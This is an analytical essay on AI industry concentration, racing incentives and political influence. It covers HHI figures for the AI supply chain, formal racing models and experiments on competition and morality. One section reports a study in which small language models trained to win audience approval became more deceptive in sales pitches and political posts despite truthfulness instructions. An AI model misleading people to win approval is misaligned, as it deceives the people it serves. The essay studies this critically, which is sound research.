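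**Limits on political money** are relevant only to the political argument, and they restrict only one of several routes to influence. American courts treat independent political spending as protected speech, which rules out a simple cap. Even a total ban would leave companies with their access and expertise, and governments would still depend on them. Australia, for example, had to rely on OpenAI for the facts of the Medicare breach. Governments can reduce this dependence by hiring people who understand the technology and giving them the power to inspect company records.

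### How concentrated the supply chain is

The antimonopoly argument rests on a factual claim that one can measure. The usual tool is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each *s* is one firm's share in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, while four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one very large firm and many small ones scores higher than one with the same number of equal firms. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023.

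In cloud computing, for example, Amazon had 29 percent of worldwide spending in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). The squares of these shares are 841, 400 and 169, which add up to 1,410. Including the smaller providers would make little difference. Ten equal firms sharing the remaining 38 percent would add only 144 points.

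Akimitsu applies the index to the whole supply chain, using figures available in July 2026. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score:

| Layer or step | Largest firm's share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, by use on one platform | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 29% (Amazon) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
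| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI processors | about 86% | at least 7,400 | at most 1.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

The figure for processors is the square of the largest share alone, so the true value is a little higher. Models and cloud computing, which get most of the political attention, are below the official threshold, while the steps in making chips are far above it. American antitrust law has little power over some of the worst bottlenecks because ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese. Akimitsu therefore recommends industrial policy for those layers, such as building new capacity at home.

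These numbers may overstate competition in the upper layers for two reasons. First, the model figure comes from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. Its customers have already chosen a tool that makes switching easy. Most people who use ChatGPT do not go through OpenRouter, so the market for consumer chatbots is probably more concentrated. Second, the index does not measure ties between layers. It counts Anthropic as an independent firm even though the company depends on Amazon and Google. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that their analysis leaves out vertical integration, which is a major concern for Narechania and Sitaraman.

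A high concentration score can also mislead, since a firm may have a large market share because it is better than its rivals. Economists warn against inferring market power from concentration alone. The inference is safer in chipmaking than elsewhere, because a company that needs the most advanced lithography machines can buy them only from ASML.

Newer cloud data suggest a slight increase in concentration. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) puts the combined share of the three largest providers at 67 percent, compared with 63 percent in late 2025, though the two figures may not be directly comparable. Even if the three were equal in size, their shares alone would give an index of almost 1,500. New firms are still entering the market. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, grew within two years from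 almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue, a little over 1 percent of the market.

### Signs of strong competition

Falling prices are the best-known evidence against an AI monopoly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 percent each quarter, or about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of doctoral-level science dropped from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

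Prices fell fastest, by 66 percent a quarter, soon after a model first reached a given score, and half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. The data cannot separate those two causes. A monopolist whose costs fell 13-fold would probably cut its prices too, though by less. Companies that are losing money may also be selling below cost to win customers, in which case prices could rise once some of them give up.

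Open-weight models are better evidence of competition, because they give customers an alternative that no supplier can take away. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model and run it, or pay one of many hosting companies to do so. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before 3 December 2026 a publicly available closed model had first matched the benchmark score of each of that day's best open-weight models. The gap was 93 days for the leader, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American model, Amazon's Ergo.

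A developer can therefore charge monopoly prices only for tasks that its newest models can do and three-month-old models cannot. If OpenAI doubled the price of routine work such as summarising documents, customers could switch to Kimi. Until recently that threat was mostly theoretical. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue soar. Investors now worry that models will become a commodity, with thin profits for everyone who makes them.

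The gap is wider for some abilities. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Customers who need the strongest available defence against hackers have fewer options than those who only need text summarised.

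Goldstein and Salib argue that this kind of fast following will last. By one estimate, the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. They compare this to a railway boom in which the price of laying track halved every eight months, so the first company to build a line would soon face a rival that had built one for far less. They also doubt that user data will entrench the leaders, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise in virtual environments that engineers build.

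Their case is weaker at the frontier. They treat $1 billion as the price of a leading model and consider that small compared with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of $13 billion. But according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money went on serving customers, so not all of it is a barrier to entry. Still, very few companies can raise such sums, and those that do mostly have to buy from the concentrated layers below.

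Open weights do not remove that dependence. A hosting company that runs Kimi still needs chips, and one firm designs most of them. Narechania and Sitaraman concluded in 2024 that open-source development was only an imperfect substitute for other competition, partly for reasons like this. The alternative also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models and on American law continuing to allow their use. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

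Breaking up model developers would therefore target the layer that seems to need intervention least. The antimonopoly argument is much stronger when applied to chipmaking bottlenecks and to cloud companies' stakes in the developers they supply. The incentive argument does not depend on market concentration. Fierce competition between developers makes it more plausible, because it describes companies with little room to sacrifice profit.

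### Speed, state rivals and responsibility

Narechania and Sitaraman reject opponents' objection that structural reform is too slow for AI because antitrust cases take so long. They argue that although models change quickly, the same kinds of company have controlled chips and clouds through several generations of models, so rules for those layers of the supply chain would not soon go out of date. They also prefer rules that apply in advance, which can take effect without a long trial.

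The reply works for market power but not for dangerous models. If a model released next spring can help someone design a pathogen, separating its developer from its cloud supplier will do little to reduce that danger. Some structural tools are faster than others, and an authority can oppose a merger within months, but none of them is a way to check whether a model is safe. Someone who worries mainly about catastrophes in the next two years therefore has good reason to start with firm-level regulation, whatever they think of capitalism.

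A different problem for the incentive argument is that governments race too. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built nuclear weapons and rockets in competition with the United States. Sanders and Schneier describe China as having a different political and economic system, whose developers produce smaller, more affordable models and give them away. They also say that China is betting on such models to gain wide use and perhaps national influence. A state with that aim can have as much reason to hurry as a company does. Even the Jacobin essay includes national economic competition and profit among the ends that distort AI.

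Supporters of public control can answer that it would remove at least one source of pressure. American developers race against each other as well as against China, while a single public laboratory would have only foreign rivals. But that laboratory would be a monopoly, and antimonopoly reformers would have as much reason to oppose it as they would a private monopoly. Several competing public laboratories would avoid that problem but would bring back some of the racing.

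Blaming "the system" can also excuse the people who make decisions. An executive who releases an unsafe model can say that a rival would have released one anyway, and a critic who blames capitalism for everything seems to agree. But some people at these companies have chosen differently. The Jacobin essay begins with David Robinson of OpenAI and Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, who resigned in September 2026 because they thought their employers were not taking the risks to human survival seriously.

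Structural reformers can accept all of this. Pressure makes a bad decision more likely but not unavoidable. A bonus for fast deliveries, for example, leads to more speeding, but each driver is still liable for the fine. Reformers who accept both points need to support penalties for people and companies as well as changes to the market. Suspending all penalties until the market has changed would leave today's decisions to the people who benefit most from making them badly.

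## Formal models of racing and political influence

Structural reformers and supporters of rules both believe that the incentives created by rivalry make developers cut back on safety. Reformers add that companies use market power to gain political power, and vice versa. Researchers have built mathematical models of both processes. These models can show what would have to be true for each claim to hold, and which reforms would help if it did, but they can't show how OpenAI or Google actually behaves.

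### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

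A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. Or the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ. It will overtake if

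*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it took full precautions instead, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.8, giving it an expected payoff of almost 0.8, compared with 0.5 if the leader won safely. When the leader's safety level is 0.4, the follower expects 0.2 whether or not it overtakes, so it has no reason to do so. The leader then wins with a 60 percent chance of disaster, and any other team in its position would have made the same choice. If enmity is only 0.2, Δ/*e* equals 1 and the leader takes full precautions.

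Adding teams makes a narrow lead more likely. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the next is 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, or a third with two teams and a sixth with five. The formula for known capabilities then gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% | 19% |
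| 3 | 75% | 53% | 26% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 39% |

Structural reforms can therefore have opposite effects on risk. Splitting up frontier developers raises it by adding teams, while sharing the gains reduces it by lowering enmity. Five teams with an enmity of 0.2 are slightly safer than two with an enmity of 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, whereas antitrust authorities usually want leading rivals to stay separate. Unlike a breakup, making a cloud company sell its stake in a developer doesn't add a team to the race.

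A company's enmity toward its rivals depends partly on the size of the prize, so a law could change it. Suppose a company values a safe outcome for its own sake as much as the profit from winning, and each is worth 1. Its own safe win is worth 2 and a rival's is worth 1, so its enmity is 0.5. A 75 percent tax on the winner's profit lowers the value of its own win to 1.25 and leaves the rival's at 1. A rival's win is now worth 80 percent as much as its own, and enmity falls to 0.2. A profits tax might therefore calm a race, even though it would leave a flattering chatbot more profitable than an honest one. The tax would have no effect on enmity if the company cared only about profit, because a rival's win would then be worth nothing to it at any tax rate.

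Armstrong and colleagues don't analyse a legal minimum for safety, but one is easy to add to their model. If no team may go below 0.7, the chance of disaster is at most 30 percent however many teams compete. A minimum can help even if the leader already exceeds it. In the first example, the leader held its safety down to 0.4 because the follower could threaten to win with 0.2. A minimum of 0.3 rules out that threat, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.5 and still win. However, *s* stands for the true chance of a safe outcome, which no inspector can observe. A real rule has to specify tests and procedures instead, and the results may not correspond closely to *s*.

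The finding that more teams mean more danger depends on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than precautions, extra teams can make the race safer. With capabilities between 0 and 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the paper's formula for this case gives a 4.7 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams skimp on precautions in this version, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. AI developers probably fall between knowing only their own capability and knowing everyone's, since they can test each other's released models but not unreleased ones.

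### When companies can change speed

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety once. In several newer models, the danger builds up over months or years, which makes it possible to separate a developer's safety effort from its speed.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a "takeoff", the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The companies divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. More capable models are more dangerous, but safety knowledge accumulates over time and reduces the danger. When the companies race, takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule that sets the share of computing power for capability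 research, takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1 percent. These figures describe a scenario, and several of the inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Each company has reason to go faster than the group would choose, because it bears only part of the danger its speed creates and hopes to beat the others to a commercial prize. Gan finds that this sharing of danger, together with ordinary impatience, would explain only a small part of the hurry. If those were the companies' only motives, they would slow down once another month of delay reduced the accumulated hazard by a certain amount. At racing speed, a month of delay would reduce it by about eleven times that amount. Competition for the prize has to explain the rest of the hurry. But Gan chose the strength of the competition to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the calculation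 shows how strong the competition would need to be and doesn't establish that it is that strong.

The model also casts doubt on rules that cover only safety effort. Making every company spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 percent, because the companies can still race. One company slowing down alone helps much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. A minimum safety requirement that looks sufficient in the older model may therefore need to be paired with a limit on speed.

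In Gan's model, adding companies makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same. If each new company adds its own danger, individual companies may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Gan also cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed.

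Having every company publish its research findings immediately would work as well as the common rule. None could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research added, so the companies would slow to the coordinated pace without a regulator. Gan warns, however, that real releases come late, leave things out and help foreign rivals. Partial sharing might even backfire. If it brought competitors closer together but still let them gain an edge by cutting safety, it would shrink the lead that protects safety in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

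All of this depends on safety knowledge accumulating over time. If it didn't, going slowly would only mean living longer with dangerous models, and racing would be less risky.

Companies might also slow down without any rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while a safety threshold rises steadily. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Both race if the danger is low. If it is high, racing cannot last, and self-interest is enough to make the leader pause. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

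Their formulas indicate how high the risk must be before firms hold back. Suppose profits grow by 20 percent a year if both firms race and by 10 percent if both keep to the safety threshold. Keeping to the threshold is better for both only if racing carries a risk of disaster above roughly 10 percent a year. At 5 percent they would race, although most of the public would presumably find that risk appalling. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits. This is a strong argument for regulation, because even companies capable of restraint may start far too late.

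*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a bigger catastrophe would not deter racing. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of disaster whichever company deploys first. A company that lets its rival go first faces the same risk and also loses the prize. Because the expected harm is the same either way, it doesn't affect the company's decision, however large it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the harm does affect the decision, because a firm that pauses can count on its rival's own interest in avoiding disaster. The two models differ on whether one company's restraint leads to another's.

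Whether disclosure makes a race safer depends on whether firms can react to what they learn. Armstrong and colleagues model teams that choose only once, and find that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can react, and find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build up a lead in secret before its rival responds. AI companies adjust their plans constantly, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model seems the better guide to disclosure laws, and it suggests that those laws should cover models still in internal use.

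### When a divided industry would merge again

Breaking up an AI company adds competitors to the race only while the new companies survive. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, examine why AI markets may tend towards a few large firms. The fixed cost of training favours large developers, as Narechania argued, and so does a model's ability to serve many industries. The number of developers the market can support depends on whether market revenue grows faster than the cost of staying at the frontier.

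Suppose customers pay the whole industry $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $20 billion a year to keep up. The market can support three developers. If a court split them into six and each still had to spend $20 billion, they would together lose $60 billion a year until some failed, merged or stopped building frontier models. If the $60 billion doubled and the cost of keeping up stayed the same, all six could survive. But six rivals would probably charge less than three, which would shrink the $60 billion and make survival harder.

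Korinek and Vipra don't know which will grow faster. In September 2023 they described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and many observers thought prices barely covered running costs. But Korinek and Vipra point out that online platforms also had years of fierce competition and heavy losses before a few survivors took over and earned monopoly profits. Falling prices and many rivals are good evidence that the market is competitive now, but much weaker evidence that it will be in ten years.

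Feedback loops, such as user data improving a model and so attracting more users, could speed up a shake-out. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model this loop in a market of equal firms. In their model, the market tips to a single winner when firms learn from new data faster than old data loses its value, even if nobody sets predatory prices or blocks new entrants. Above that threshold, splitting a monopolist into equal firms would only restart the competition to become the next monopolist. For example, if one of two firms gains a lead of one percentage point in market share and the extra data multiplies that lead by 1.5 each year, the gap passes 38 points within nine years. With a multiplier of 0.7, the gap fades away.

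The result depends on user data being important. Korinek and Vipra say such data is not the main source of improvement, and they cite work by Joshua Gans showing that lagging firms can even benefit if the value of extra data falls off quickly. They describe another loop that may matter more, in which the developer with the best internal model can use it to build the next one faster, and could keep pulling ahead unless progress becomes much harder. So far this loop has not opened a large gap between released models. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind.

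A break-up would last longer if it came with remedies for whatever caused the concentration. Korinek and Vipra suggest data sharing to weaken the data loop, common technical standards to make switching easier, and mandatory sharing of research results to keep the leader from extending its lead. Sharing research could also slow the race if it came close to Gan's ideal. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge, however, that if models become dangerous enough, open release may no longer be acceptable, and governments may have to give up some competition for safety.

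Structural separation doesn't increase the number of companies in the race, but it can raise prices. If a chip company, a cloud company and a developer each add 20 percent to their costs, the customer pays 73 percent more than the original cost. A single company that owned all three might charge less and still make more money. Korinek and Vipra weigh this advantage against the risk that such a company will cut off rivals that need its chips or computing capacity.

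### How far market power can buy political power

Luigi Zingales describes a loop in which market power and political power reinforce each other. If nothing stopped it, one company could come to control both the market and the government. In *Market Competition and Political Influence*, Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022) modeled this loop formally and found that it has a limit.

In one model, two firms compete, and one of them, the leader, has better technology. A self-interested policymaker can shut the other firm out by imposing a minimum technology standard that only the leader meets. In return, the policymaker gets a fixed share of the protection's value, which is the difference between the leader's profit as a monopolist and its profit against a competitor.

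Suppose the leader would earn $100 million a year alone and $60 million against its rival, and the policymaker takes a quarter of the difference for excluding the rival. The policymaker gets $10 million and the leader keeps $90 million. The excluded firm stops improving, so the protected leader can get further ahead. Up to this point, the loop works as Zingales describes.

Now suppose the leader could improve its technology enough to earn $105 million alone and $90 million with a competitor. Protection would be worth only $15 million, and the policymaker's share would fall to $3.75 million. A patient policymaker would rather lift the standard for a while, let the other firm catch up, and sell protection again at a higher price. The leader expects this, so it compares the $90 million it would earn after improving, minus the cost of the investment, with the $90 million and protection it keeps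 if it doesn't improve. It therefore stops improving, and the public is left with a protected monopoly and stagnant technology.

The outcome depends on the excluded firm being ready to return. Callander and colleagues also consider what happens if it leaves permanently after being shut out for long enough. The policymaker must then let it compete occasionally to keep it from leaving, and technology advances further. The firm eventually leaves anyway, and the survivor becomes a monopolist with no reason to pay for protection, because it needs none. A company that spends little on politics may therefore have a great deal of market power.

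A policymaker who cared only about the public and couldn't make binding promises would never grant protection, so the two firms would compete. A selfish policymaker who could make binding promises would do more harm than one who couldn't, because a credible threat to withdraw protection could make the leader stop improving even earlier.

Frontier AI does not look stagnant, so the later part of the story fits it badly. The early part is more worrying for supporters of firm-level regulation, because the policymaker's tool is a technical standard. A testing requirement that only the largest developers could afford would work the same way. But the model is not very reassuring for structural reformers either. Stronger competition gives a selfish policymaker more protection to sell, so changing the market without changing politics may achieve little. Callander and colleagues point to AT&T, the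 American telephone monopoly that agreed to a break-up in 1982. Its regional successors merged, and much of the industry became concentrated again.

The model leaves out a common kind of lobbying, in which rivals want the same thing. Suppose a weak safety law would save one large AI company $900 million. The company would be willing to spend almost that much to get the law passed. If a court split it into three, each part would save $300 million and would prefer the other two to pay for the lobbying. A trade association could divide the cost among them, but probably not perfectly. A break-up might therefore reduce political spending. This fits the model in *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2021), in which mergers raise lobbying under certain conditions. But a break-up could also increase spending if the new companies wanted different laws, because they would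 lobby against each other.

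## Experiments on competition and on political donations

Experiments can test the formal models' assumptions that people cut corners under pressure from rivals and that money can sway politicians. A researcher divides people into two groups at random, changes the conditions for one group and compares how the groups behave. Because the groups are chosen by chance, a large enough difference between them probably comes from the conditions. This is a good way to test whether the same actor would behave differently in other surroundings, but nobody can assign frontier developers to markets at random, so the evidence comes from students, online volunteers, small language models and congressional offices.

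### Money or a mouse

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) had people choose between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were left over from animal research and would otherwise have died, so anyone who refused the money saved a real animal. Some participants decided alone whether to take €10. Others bargained in pairs, and if a buyer and a seller agreed on how to split €20, they received the money and a mouse died. Of those deciding alone, 46 percent took the €10, while 72 percent of the sellers accepted €10 or less. When the choice had no moral side, it made little difference whether people decided alone or bargained.

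Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) describes another, larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, in which the price of a mouse's life fell steeply. If each buyer could make one purchase, at most seven mice could die. When all nine sellers wanted to trade, a seller who refused would save one mouse, but another would die in its place. An executive who expects a rival to release a dangerous model anyway is in much the same position.

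Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, called the conclusion that markets erode morals unfounded and interpreted the results in the opposite way. A later experiment, reported by Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, challenged the conclusion more strongly. They noticed that the people deciding alone had chosen once, while the pairs had bargained for ten rounds. Falk and Szech had counted a seller as willing to kill if the seller accepted €10 or less in any round. The gap could therefore have come from the market or from the repetition.

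Bartling and colleagues varied the two separately. Their participants could take a share of 20 Swiss francs, but doing so cancelled a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. These are the shares willing to take 10 francs or less at least once:

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition made a large difference, but the market had no clear effect. Part of the rise comes from judging people by their worst round. Judged by their median answer, about 57 percent were willing in each ten-round group, still well above 42 percent. In the ten-round group without a market, 57 people changed their answers between rounds. Of these, 51 would take 10 francs or less in at least one round, but only 24 would do so in every round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that behaving well in one round may make people feel entitled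 to a lapse in another.

An AI company also faces the same choice repeatedly, each time it decides whether a model has had enough testing. If repetition lowers standards, a monopolist's standards would fall too, and breaking up the company would not help. The result is about students and leprosy donations, though, so applying it to AI companies is speculative. Bartling and colleagues conclude only that the mouse experiment does not show the harm it seemed to show, and they do not claim that markets are harmless.

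### Forty-five designs for one question

The trouble with the mouse experiment shows how much a result can depend on the details of a single design. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Competition and moral behavior* by inviting other research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They received 95 designs and picked 50 at random, of which 45 were run. In January 2022, 18,123 people took part online, about 400 per design, and roughly half of them competed.

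In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence for each answer they said was correct. Those in the competition group got another 70 pence if they reported a higher score than an opponent. The gap between reported and true scores measured cheating. In another design, people competed for a £10 prize by positioning sliders on a screen, then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity.

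Huber and colleagues pooled all 45 designs and found that competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.144. A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another. If you picked at random one person who had competed and one who had not, the one who had competed would behave worse about 52 times in 100. The gap in the mouse experiment was about 0.5 standard deviations, but it included the effect of repetition.

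Results varied between designs far more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three out of ten such designs, even with unlimited participants. At the usual 5 percent level, competition had a harmful effect in seven designs, a beneficial effect in two, and no statistically clear effect in 36.

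There are other reasons not to rely heavily on the average. The teams rated each other's designs, and Huber and colleagues found no clear evidence of harm when they analysed the better-rated half separately. In four designs, people in one group dropped out noticeably more often than in the other, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to about 0.066.

The theory of racing predicts harm from competition only where bad behaviour helps someone win. It could do so in 26 designs, including the puzzle task, where lying could earn the bonus. In the other 19, such as the charity task, bad behaviour gave no competitive advantage. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the two kinds of design, but they had too few designs to detect a modest one.

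It is hard to know how far these results apply to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The average bonus could be no more than £1.70, and participants competed against strangers for at most 15 minutes. AI executives know their rivals, answer to investors and have fortunes at stake. Larger stakes make cheating more tempting, but people who are caught also have more to lose.

The experiments also leave out selection. A volunteer who reported an honest score lost only a little money, but a company that refuses to lower its standards may lose customers and investors until it is no longer at the frontier. Competition could therefore lower the standards of a whole industry without making anybody less honest, because careful companies would shrink while careless ones grew. The small effect on individuals is thus only weak evidence against the racing model, though it is better evidence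 against the idea that competition corrupts the people who take part in it.

### Training language models to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) replaced the people with language models, which they could retrain. They had a model write two versions of a sales pitch from a product description, a campaign statement from a candidate's biography, or a social media post from a news article. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played twenty audience members with different personalities, each of whom chose the version they preferred. El and Zou trained the writing model to produce more texts like the winning ones. In a second training method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

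El and Zou generated the texts with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small open-weight models far weaker than frontier models. They trained the models on 1,024 items for each task and tested them on 1,024 others. To measure deception, they had GPT-4o compare each text with its source. One trained model, for example, advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. People checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgments and agreed with 88.

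These are the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained self rose above 50 percent:

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | False or misleading texts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
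| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou's abstract gives the increases in relative terms, which makes them look more dramatic. Its "188.6% more disinformation" is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Its 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing is about three extra pitches per thousand from Llama, which could easily be noise, since GPT-4o's estimate for the untrained Llama ranged from 1.8 to 2.5 percent over three runs. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9 percent gain in vote share with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation from Qwen, which had a different kind of training.

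El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members defined by age, income and education instead of personality. The trained models still won more often. Misleading sales pitches rose by 18 percent on average and populist rhetoric by 19 percent, but disinformation in the election task did not rise. The results for sales and populism therefore look more reliable than the one for disinformation.

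People also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of the 925 pairs El and Zou showed them, or 56 percent. But these people never received the products. A customer whose silicone case turned out to be plastic could return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that feedback from real users might discourage fabrication. Such feedback would be less likely to discourage false claims that customers can't check, such as claims about how carefully a developer tested its model.

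The experiment did not vary the number of competitors. The same model wrote both versions, and the training rewarded whichever one pleased the audience. A monopolist that trained its chatbot to sell more would be doing the same thing. The results therefore support the argument that the pursuit of profit causes harm, but provide little evidence about market concentration.

El and Zou suggest testing for deception during training and suppressing it. A regulator could require this, although no set of tests would catch every kind of deception. When they tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training models for sales or social media attention. American law already bans deceptive selling, so part of the remedy may be to enforce it against companies whose models write deceptive advertisements.

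### Donors and congressional offices

Structural reformers also claim that money gives companies political power. Comparing donors with non-donors cannot settle this, because donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them and might have met them anyway. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem by running an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical.

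In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, asking them to meet some of the group's members who lived in their districts. All the prospective visitors had donated to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called them "local campaign donors", and the other 127 emails called them "local constituents". No email claimed that the visitors had donated to the politician who received it.

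| Most senior person at the meeting | "Constituents" | "Donors" | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

Describing the visitors as donors did not clearly improve their chances of getting a meeting, but it got them meetings with more senior people. The percentages are based on small numbers of meetings. Twelve of the 64 "donor" groups met a senior official, compared with seven of the 127 "constituent" groups, and only eight groups across both conditions met a member of Congress. There is good evidence that donors get better access, but the claim that they get three or four times as much is much less certain.

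Kalla and Broockman could not tell why the offices favoured donors. Staff may have hoped for money, or they may have expected donors to know or care more about the bill. In an interview for Sunlight Foundation's *Does money buy access in Washington?* (2014), Kalla and Broockman said that members who had raised more money or came from more competitive districts were no more likely to favour donors, though the sample was too small to show anything but a large difference. If staff simply favour people who seem well informed, limits on donations will do little.

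The visitors were ordinary people who had given unspecified sums. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman reason that big donors must get access even more easily. That is plausible, but a large AI company may not need to donate to get access. Sam Altman would probably get a meeting with congressional leaders even if OpenAI had never spent money on politics. Donating may make more difference for lesser-known groups. Meetings with donors also leave officials less time for everyone else, including people harmed by AI products.

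Better access might not change any laws. Only nine legislators signed on to the chemical bill during the experiment, in equal proportions from the two groups, and the bill never came to a vote. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer tested lobbying's effect on legislators more directly. They ran four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no effect. Those lobbyists offered expertise, which is gentler pressure than a super PAC's threat to spend millions against a legislator at the next election.

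## How AI companies have behaved under the same pressures

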